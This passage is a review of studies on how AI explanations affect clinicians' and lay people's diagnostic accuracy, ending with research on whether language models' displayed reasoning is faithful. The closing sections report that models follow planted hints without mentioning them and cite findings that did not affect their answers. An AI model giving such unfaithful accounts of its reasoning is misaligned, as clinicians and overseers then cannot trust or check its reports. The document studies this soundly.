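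The model assumes that explanations seem equally good whether the advice is right or wrong, because the AI writes them to fit its answer without access to the correct one. Khanna and colleagues do not report asking anyone to rate the explanations. If those for right answers were better, a student who found them more convincing would have been responding to useful evidence.

### Most of the damage came from the bare advice

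Wrong advice can do great harm even without an explanation. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right option, grouped by whether their first answer was right. The figures for beliefs before the advice come from the draft by Khanna and colleagues.

| First answer | Advice | Before advice | After bare advice | After explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
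| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who began with the right answer lost 44 points of accuracy when the AI contradicted them without giving a reason. They lost another 14 points when it gave an explanation, so about three-quarters of the total loss came from the advice itself. Similarly, in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians' accuracy fell 11 points when they were shown biased scores without heat maps.

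Explanations helped most when students started with the wrong answer and the AI gave correct advice, adding nearly 14 points. They made almost no difference when the student and the AI agreed on the right answer, since there was little room to improve.

The averages also suggest that the AI failed on cases that students found hard. About three in ten students seem to have started with the right answer when the AI was wrong, compared with about six in ten when it was right. This limited the harm, because most students were already wrong when the AI was. An AI that made mistakes on easy cases could do more harm, unless those mistakes were also easier to spot.

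Among students who saw no explanation, those who saw percentages, a visible sign of doubt, did better after wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation (18.2% against 10.4%), but slightly worse after right advice (85.7% against 89.0%). With explanations, the advantage after wrong advice shrank to about four points (11.6% against 7.3%).

Khanna and colleagues say that showing percentages more than doubled the harm from explanations, from 3.1 points to 6.6, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. The display with percentages also included a second option, which may sometimes have been the right one, so the two displays did not give quite the same information.

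### Good explanations for wrong advice

The students' explanations differed both in quality and in the advice they supported, and Kayser and colleagues examined these two factors separately. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays (advice alone, or advice with a saliency map, text, or both). The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

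The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70%. They told participants that each display came from a different AI, so that opinions of one would not carry over to the next. They also randomized the order of the displays, required three-minute breaks and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants.

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median of the radiologists' ratings for correctness and named the four combinations.

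| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing | Misleading |
| **Right advice** | Confusing | Convincing |

An explanation can be good even when the advice is wrong. In one of the study's cases, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. Bleeding, infection and fluid can all cause hazy white areas on an X-ray, so an explanation may describe the haze and its position correctly but name the wrong cause. The radiologists rated the explanations for this case highly, and these explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed part of the lung, but its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

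Over all 80 cases, the four displays led to about the same accuracy. That average hid large differences:

- **Wrong advice:** participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a saliency map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a saliency map alone.
- **Misleading explanations:** text made participants about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.
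- **Confusing explanations:** text led to higher accuracy than a saliency map (by 6.6 points) or the combination (by 5.7 points), because participants tended to accept the right advice anyway.

Text explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI, whatever the explanation's quality. They agreed 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step text as with short answers.

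With saliency maps, by contrast, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation when the quality of the map did not match the advice (a good map for wrong advice or a poor one for right advice). This suggests that they used the map as evidence. Perhaps a red patch in the wrong place is easier to notice than an error in a fluent sentence.

Combining text with a saliency map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone, 4.5 points higher than with a saliency map alone, and 4.3 or 6.3 points higher than with no explanation (the paper gives both figures). Someone who sees both can check whether the text and the map describe the same part of the lung.

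On average, participants ranked text explanations first, even though these left them most vulnerable to wrong advice. The combination came a close second, followed by no explanation and then saliency maps. Participants also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier.

The differences between the four combinations are less certain than the overall pattern. Several only just reached statistical significance, and the study made many comparisons. The radiologists rated each type of explanation separately, so the cases counted as misleading for text were not always those counted as misleading for saliency maps. Some of the apparent difference between formats may therefore come from differences in how hard the X-rays were.

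### Is a poor explanation a useful warning?

If explanations tend to be worse when the advice is wrong, a doctor can use their quality to judge the advice. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. It gives good explanations in 56 of those cases, but in only 9 of the 30 it gets wrong. A doctor who reads a good explanation can expect the advice to be right 86% of the time (56 of 65). If the explanation is poor, the figure is only 40% (14 of 35), so she should review the case again.

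Kayser and colleagues found much less correct information in explanations of wrong advice than in explanations of right advice. This could be consistent with the assumption by Khanna and colleagues that explanations are equally persuasive in both cases, because an explanation can contain more false statements and still read just as well. Low quality is then a useful warning only to a doctor who checks the statements against the patient or the scan, and who knows enough to do so.

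The warning also fails in the misleading cases, which careful checking makes worse. A doctor who confirms that the haze is where the explanation says it is has more reason to believe the AI, even though it has named the wrong cause. More accurate explanations would therefore help when the advice is right but could make the remaining errors harder to catch. To catch them, the doctor would also need to know what the explanation leaves out, such as a finding that points to another disease.

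It is unclear how often doctors would meet each combination in practice, because Kayser and colleagues chose their 80 cases from 160 so that every level of explanation quality would be well represented. A hospital's system might produce far fewer misleading explanations than theirs, or far more if it gave better-written explanations for the same mistakes.

### Pointing to the place or showing an example

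Different explanations of the same advice can also change how quickly doctors accept it. A 2022 experiment compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. One marked the important part of the X-ray with boxes, and the other showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. Radiologists had written the advice and explanations, but participants believed that both came from an AI as accurate as an expert.

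| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI was right, boxes led to clearly better diagnoses than example images. One of the largest gains was for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians identified with a box and 46% with an example image. A box shows where to look for a thin fracture line, whereas another patient's X-ray shows only what a fracture can look like.

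When the advice was wrong, physicians did badly in both groups, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. There were only 429 such decisions, so even if all of them were independent, boxes could have lowered accuracy by about 11 points or raised it by about six compared with example images. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the benefit of boxes comes with extra harm. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

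The researchers also measured a form of reliance they called simple trust: how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Physicians agreed faster with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification, which is concerning when the advice is wrong.

But speed alone doesn't show that physicians skipped a check. A box shows them where to look, while an example image requires them to compare two X-rays, so an equally careful check would take less time with a box. Recordings of where physicians looked on the image could help show whether they skipped the check or just did it faster. Asking them probably wouldn't help, because their ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the groups.

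### The cost of ignoring right advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting advice that would have helped. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which rejecting helpful advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did. Between February and August 2023, 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees each read 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They worked without AI, with its predictions alone, and with both predictions and marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

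Both experts and novices sometimes overruled correct advice, especially when they were uncertain, and missed bleeds as a result. Yesil does not report how much more this reduced accuracy than following wrong advice did.

Whether under-reliance or over-reliance causes more errors depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If the AI makes 40 right suggestions and ten wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 15% of the right ones and follows 40% of the wrong ones makes six errors through under-reliance and four through over-reliance.

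The imbalance was larger in the study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists missed 1,245 chances to correct a wrong answer and gave up a right one 82 times, although the strict cutoff for a right answer inflates the first number.

Marks on the scan may help with this. When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who would otherwise read 80% of scans correctly, that would mean about 88%. However, this comparison combines the effect of the right answer with the effect of the marks. Isolating the effect of the marks would require comparing the AI with and without them, including on scans it got wrong. Yesil reports one such comparison, in which participants found the marked predictions slightly more useful than the plain ones, but this measured their opinion rather than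 their accuracy.

The same two kinds of loss can be estimated for the medical students in Wuhan. Students who saw advice without explanations lost an average of about nine points per case from under-reliance, because they did not fully accept right advice, and about four points from over-reliance, because wrong advice drew them away from the right answer. With explanations, each loss was about five points. Explanations could therefore improve average accuracy while making the AI's mistakes more harmful, because they reduced the loss from under-reliance more than they increased the loss from over-reliance.

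## Why does the same explanation help one user and mislead another?

Readers need some knowledge of the disease to check an explanation properly, so the same text may make one reader suspicious and persuade another. In the main experiment on this question, an LLM's explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy, but their accuracy was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

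### Two groups, two tasks

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. This is a different team from the one that had physicians rank language models. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. The journal version's main figures, as reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match the preprint's.

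Each lay person decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The physicians and students had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells in the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time because the researchers had chosen the photographs to reach roughly that figure. In their own tests, the model's average accuracy across the four diseases was 48%.

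Everyone saw the AI classifier's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only that, while the others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text by the language model GPT-4V. GPT-4V was given the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and had to justify it in a few bullet points. The prompt restricted it to criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

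Some participants made their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Others saw the AI's advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

The researchers asked GPT-4V to write for each audience, so lay people and physicians read different texts. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the readers, the task or the wording. Only the students did the same task as the physicians.

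### Larger gains and larger losses for lay people

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles and by half a point on melanomas.

The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
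| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM text did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the text would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

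Neither of those differences was statistically significant (p = 0.183 and 0.108), but LLM text significantly widened the gap between results after right advice and results after wrong advice, by 11 points (p = 0.032). The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that the text made lay people's answers follow the AI's more closely, but only a rough idea of how much it helped or harmed them.

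LLM text persuaded people even when the explanation was poor. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained roughly nine to twelve points more from LLM text than from heat maps or similar images. Being persuaded helped them in these cases because the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, LLM text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

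In one case, the AI mistook an unusual-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the wrong diagnosis by citing the mole's asymmetry, border and colour. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

Before the experiment, the lay participants completed a short tutorial on recognizing melanomas by features such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. GPT-4V was prompted to use the same features, so a participant who checked its explanation against the photograph would have found that the two matched.

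### Did physicians do best without an explanation?

There is only weak evidence for MIT's report that clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. Before seeing the AI's advice, physicians put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases, and the advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with LLM text. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the text.

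The groups also started at different levels. The figures below come from a statistical model that adjusts for experience and other traits. The first and last columns compare each group with the physicians who saw only the prediction.

| Display | Accuracy before AI | Gain with AI | Accuracy after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | – | +25.8 | – |
| Heat map | +6.0 | +21.6 | +1.8 |
| Similar images | +7.4 | +21.0 | +2.6 |
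| LLM text | +7.0 | +17.7 | −1.1 |

The prediction-only group improved most, but it had started lowest, probably by chance, since none of the initial differences was significant. After the advice, it was only about one point ahead of the LLM group and slightly behind the other two. When the researchers counted a case as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right, the heat map group gained most (48.8 points, compared with 45.0 for the prediction-only group and 36.9 for the LLM group). There is no sign in these results that LLM text made physicians more accurate than a bare prediction, but they also don't show that explanations limited physicians' improvement.

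LLM text may have helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. Without AI, confident physicians were hardly more accurate than doubtful ones, with a correlation of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. With LLM text the correlation was 0.49, a significant increase (p = 0.018). The correlation persisted even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened it. This could matter in a clinic because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. However, the reported p-value implies that the 0.49 comes from only about 26 physicians, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

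Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without improving their accuracy. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (2026) describes a study that found this when it compared AI support that included explanations with ordinary AI support.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their training and resisted the AI's errors.

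But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't have fallen by 21 points, as lay people's did. Even if 100 of the 153 physicians diagnosed the images before seeing the AI's advice, its wrong advice could have changed only about 29 correct answers, or about seven for each display. The number may be lower if the images the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, a physician types "ringworm" and the AI suggests pityriasis rosea. If she adopts the suggestion, she has followed wrong advice, but her score stays at zero. The lay people had only two options, so wrong advice could only change their answer from right to wrong. To find out whether physicians resisted wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often the physicians adopted it.

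Clinicians with more to lose have done worse, such as those who saw biased scores in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. A physician who always copied the AI would have been right in about 80% of cases, but they ranked the right disease first in only about 33%. They included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%, which suggests that they often added the AI's answer to their list without ranking it first. Their caution may have prevented some errors, but it made them miss far more correct leading diagnoses than they could have lost by following the AI.

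Comparing physicians with medical students avoids the difference in tasks. Xu and colleagues classed participants as fully deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other traits, the share of fully deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

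However, this measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. If the AI got two images wrong, a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored it would still have a 78% chance of missing both, and would then count as fully deferential. Students might therefore seem more deferential only because they know less dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). The people who most need help may be the easiest to mislead, but less skilled people would miss more of the images the AI got wrong even if they never saw its advice.

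The estimates don't show resilience rising steadily with clinical experience, although *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, says that it increased directly with experience. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was four points lower among those with five to ten years, 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and only three points lower among those with more than 20.

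The student comparison supports the more modest claim that people who know more about a disease are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, but it does not show that they read the explanations more critically.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People may also defer more to the AI when they see its answer before making their own diagnosis, because they may then look only for signs that support it. Someone who has already made a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's.

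Among physicians who received LLM text, the share classed as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. This was the largest increase for any display, and Columbia DBMI presents it as a weak point in physicians' resistance. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to about four people. After adjustment for other traits, it fell to 12 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.150). Physicians who saw only the prediction were about equally deferential in either order.

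Among lay people, the deferential share was seven to ten points higher when they saw the AI first, depending on the display. None of these increases was significant either, and the smallest was with LLM text. If fluent text were especially powerful as a first impression, it should have produced the largest increase among lay people, the group it otherwise swayed most.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. Physicians who diagnosed first scored two points lower than those who saw the AI first, and lay people who diagnosed first scored half a point higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance. This experiment therefore offers only limited support for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

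### Narrower gaps between skin tones

Xu and colleagues trained their models to perform similarly on light and dark skin by penalizing them when their internal features revealed an image's skin-tone group. This cut the accuracy gap between skin tones from 9.1 points to 2.1 for the melanoma model and from 14.4 points to 5.6 for the four-disease model.

People themselves were more accurate on light skin than on dark, and this gap also shrank when they used the AI. It fell from about three points to less than two for lay people, and from 4.6 points to 2.9 for physicians. But neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI narrowed the gaps. The researchers had also selected the test images partly so that participants would see balanced results, which an unselected set of patients might not give.

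The model that widened primary care physicians' gap in the experiment by Groh and colleagues was much less accurate than this one (47%, compared with about 79%). Xu and colleagues say that Groh and colleagues' improved system, which was 84% accurate, narrowed the gap, and they suggest that the AI's accuracy determines whether the gap widens or narrows. A physician who is unsure about dark skin has to rely more on the AI's advice for patients with dark skin, which helps them if the advice is usually right and may hurt them if it is often wrong.

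### Marking the spot for non-radiologists

Explanations can also help less expert readers by directing their attention. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant read eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some of the X-rays also had marks showing where the problem was. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

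The marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042), to about the level of the radiologists. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not significant (p = 0.120). The two gains differ by only about two points, and the main analysis did not test that difference, so these results don't show that the marks helped one group more than the other.

The radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right about most cases, but the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest X-ray. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' gain was also smaller because a radiologist who reads the written findings may already know where to look, so the mark adds nothing new. An internist may know what a collapsed lung is but have trouble finding its edge on the image.

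The non-radiologists rated marked advice slightly higher, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but were no more confident in their diagnoses. Radiologists' confidence depended more on the label, and was 0.32 points higher when they thought the same kind of advice came from an AI.

All the advice in this experiment was correct. The experiment therefore shows how explanations can help non-experts use good advice, but not whether the same marks would make wrong advice more misleading.

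### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Even people in the same job can respond in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. In the study, participants had to judge by eye, which nobody is trained to do.

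The clinicians assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with its estimate and an explanation. The model made its estimates by comparing parts of each image with parts of its training images. The explanation showed these matches with heat maps, indicating, for example, that a region looked like one from a fetus of about 30 weeks.

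The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Six clinicians did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days.

One clinician's estimates agreed with the AI's 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and their error fell by about seven days. This clinician wrote that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. For another clinician, agreement fell from 97% to 69% and their error rose by more than four days. The explanations had made this clinician lose interest in the algorithm's estimates. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so following it more closely was usually a good idea.

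Clinicians' confidence rose slightly when the explanations appeared, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale (p = 0.014), but their trust and reliance did not change significantly. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, and the weight of advice went from 0.65 to 0.71. The clinicians may have felt more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

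Nicolson and colleagues also had to define appropriate reliance for estimates that are never simply right or wrong. They counted a decision as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. By this rule, 66% of decisions were appropriate without explanations and 69% with them, with no detectable difference between the two. The rule does not account for how far clinicians move, so a clinician who is 30 days out and shifts by one day towards a perfect estimate counts as relying appropriately.

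The researchers found no factor measurable in advance, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, that predicted who would benefit. But with ten participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so experience could matter a good deal without the study detecting it. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more.

### What expertise does to a reason

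The most likely reason is that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while novices use it to form their view. Xu told Columbia DBMI that the explanation itself may become part of the evidence for a less experienced user.

The mole that the AI mistook for a melanoma shows how this could work. To use invented percentages, suppose 80% of melanomas are asymmetrical. A novice who has just learned the rule may assume that only 10% of harmless moles are, which would make asymmetry eight times as common in melanomas. If she started with a 50% chance of melanoma, she should now put it at 89%. A dermatologist can see that this is an unusual type of mole and may know that 60% of harmless moles of this type are asymmetrical too. If she also started at 50%, she should raise her estimate only to 57%. Both readers accept that the mole is asymmetrical, but the novice overestimates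 how strongly this suggests melanoma because she doesn't know how common asymmetry is in harmless moles of this type.

This kind of knowledge is task-specific, so a medical degree does not guarantee it. The primary care physicians' 11.5% accuracy suggests that they knew too little about the four skin diseases to refute many explanations in this way. If they did resist wrong advice, they may simply have been cautious about AI in general, which would also explain why they made so little use of right advice. An experienced internist reading an X-ray, or a sonographer judging a fetus's age by eye, may likewise be closer to a novice than their job title suggests.

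Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice because its reasons are unfamiliar. One clinician in the ultrasound experiment objected that the model's boxes covered an area with too many artefacts for a person to analyse by eye, though perhaps the algorithm could. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match how they made their own estimates. But this mismatch doesn't mean the model is wrong, since it may be more accurate than a clinician because it uses details people can't see.

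## Does the reasoning on display show how the model reached its answer?

The reasoning a model displays often does not show how it reached its answer. In tests on medical exam questions, researchers deleted the findings that language models cited, one at a time, and most deletions did not change the answer. The models also followed planted hints, often without mentioning them in their explanations. Doctors can still catch many errors by checking whether the written reasoning is medically sound, but this check can't reveal an influence that the text leaves out.

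### The case for readable reasoning

Language models can state reasons in the form doctors use with each other. Zohny calls this reasoning transparency in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, a 2025 post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog. It differs from mechanistic transparency, which is insight into the calculations inside the system. Zohny's example is AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients and plans their care over several visits. AMIE sets out the options and links its recommendations to clinical guidelines, so a doctor can look up the guideline and object if it doesn't support the advice. In a blinded study with simulated patients, 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed the guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians.

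In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tried to make models reason in ways that medical schools teach. They used one prompt to elicit a differential diagnosis, another to elicit an argument from physiology, and a third to elicit a series of probabilities. In an example for the third prompt, the chance of a fat embolism after hip surgery starts at 0.05%. Pinpoint bleeding in the skin raises it to 5%, confusion to 10% and the recent operation to 60%.

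Savage and colleagues suggest that doctors can use such a rationale to judge the answer. In a sample of 100 rationales by GPT-4, 65% of those for wrong answers contained false statements, compared with 18% of those for right answers. With the best prompt, GPT-4 diagnosed 78% of exam cases correctly. At that accuracy, a rationale without false statements would raise the chance that the answer is right to 89%, and one with a false statement would lower it to about 50%. Doctors who can spot the false statements can therefore use them as a warning, even if GPT-4 reached its answer in some other way.

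The model may well have reached its answer in a different way from the reasoning it displays. GPT-4's accuracy was 76% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and between 72% and 78% with prompts for clinical styles of reasoning, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Savage and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that GPT-4 found the diagnosis in its usual way and then wrote it up in the requested style.

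### Deleting a reason or planting a hint

Suppose a language model diagnoses the 67-year-old woman with pneumonia and cites her fever, cough and the dense patch on her X-ray. A researcher can delete the cough from the case description and ask the model again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the cough may have played no part in it. The researcher can also change a finding, or edit the model's written steps and have it continue from there.

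Researchers can test whether an explanation omits something that influenced the model's answer by adding a hint to the input, such as a note that a colleague suspects heart failure. If the model changes its diagnosis to heart failure but its explanation cites only the X-ray, the explanation has left out the note's influence.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and no important cause is missing. They also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would include its mistakes.

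Deleting one reason at a time can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely at first, and each of the woman's three findings independently makes pneumonia four times as likely relative to heart failure. Together they put the odds at 64 to 1, or a 98% chance of pneumonia. Without the cough, the odds are still 16 to 1, or 94%, so the diagnosis doesn't change even though the model used all three findings.

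Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, reduced this problem by measuring shifts in probability. They asked each model the same question 50 times, removed one piece of information and asked again. They then compared two quantities:

actual effect = average of D(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original question)

stated effect = share of explanations that present the information as an influence

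D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. If a question has two options and the probability of the first falls from 90% to 60%, the divergence is 0.31. Faithfulness is the correlation between the actual and stated effects, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the information that matters most.

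One question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure was 88/55 and her pulse 55. In the emergency department she was alert, oriented and noted to be anorexic, and she refused further fluids and later her meals. The options for the best long-term treatment included cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care. The table shows three of the effects for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

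| Information | Actual effect | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor reading these explanations would conclude that the patient's low blood pressure and slow pulse had strongly influenced the answer. Her mental state had the largest effect of any information in the question, but the explanations never mentioned it. Across 30 medical questions, the faithfulness score was 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5. The sample was too small to rank the models (the 90% interval for Claude ran from 0.01 to 0.59).

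### Right answers and unused reasons

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler deletion test on more questions. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked them to write out their reasoning, name the key clinical concepts and choose an answer. The paper defines three measures.

The explanation stability index shows how similar a model's reasoning is when it answers the same question ten times. Software converts each reasoning text into a list of numbers, e, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index is the average similarity over all 45 pairs of runs, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction:

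explanation stability = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j, with n = 10

The causal faithfulness score comes from removing each cited concept from the question in turn:

causal faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

The perturbation stability score concerns harmless rewording. Its main component is:

answer stability = paraphrases that get the original answer / all paraphrases (three per question)

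The table also includes how often each model gave the same answer when asked the unchanged question again.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation stability | Causal faithfulness | Answer stability | Same answer when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
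| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

By this test, only about a quarter of the cited concepts affected the answer. (The abstract gives 23.3%, but the six scores average 25%.) MedGemma was the most accurate model and the most stable under rewording, but its faithfulness score was below average.

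The paper's worked example shows how the score can mislead. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini what further tests would probably find in a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial features. The mother's substance use also made no difference. DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism counted as causal along with the heart defect, for a score of 3/5, or 0.60.

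But those last two concepts are conclusions the model drew, and the case description as printed doesn't mention them. It is unclear what the researchers could have removed. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer to this question after one of the three harmless paraphrases, so some of the changes after a removal may have been random too.

The same problem affects the overall scores, because the test counts any change of answer as evidence that the removed concept mattered. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so two runs on an unchanged question would differ at least 27% of the time. If its answers varied as much in the deletion test, that randomness alone could account for OpenBioLLM's faithfulness score of 0.28.

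### Why accuracy and agreement didn't predict faithfulness

Faithfulness scores averaged 0.21 for right answers and 0.40 for wrong ones. Scores were also lower when a model answered a question more consistently (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often find right answers through shortcuts, such as a familiar pattern in the question, and then cite plausible concepts that did not affect the answer.

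That may be true, but the test would produce the same result even if the models took no shortcuts. A case that models diagnose easily often has several findings that point to the same disease, so removing one rarely changes the answer. A model that is wrong is often unsure, and almost any edit can change its answer. The score therefore partly measures how fragile an answer is, and fragile answers are more often wrong.

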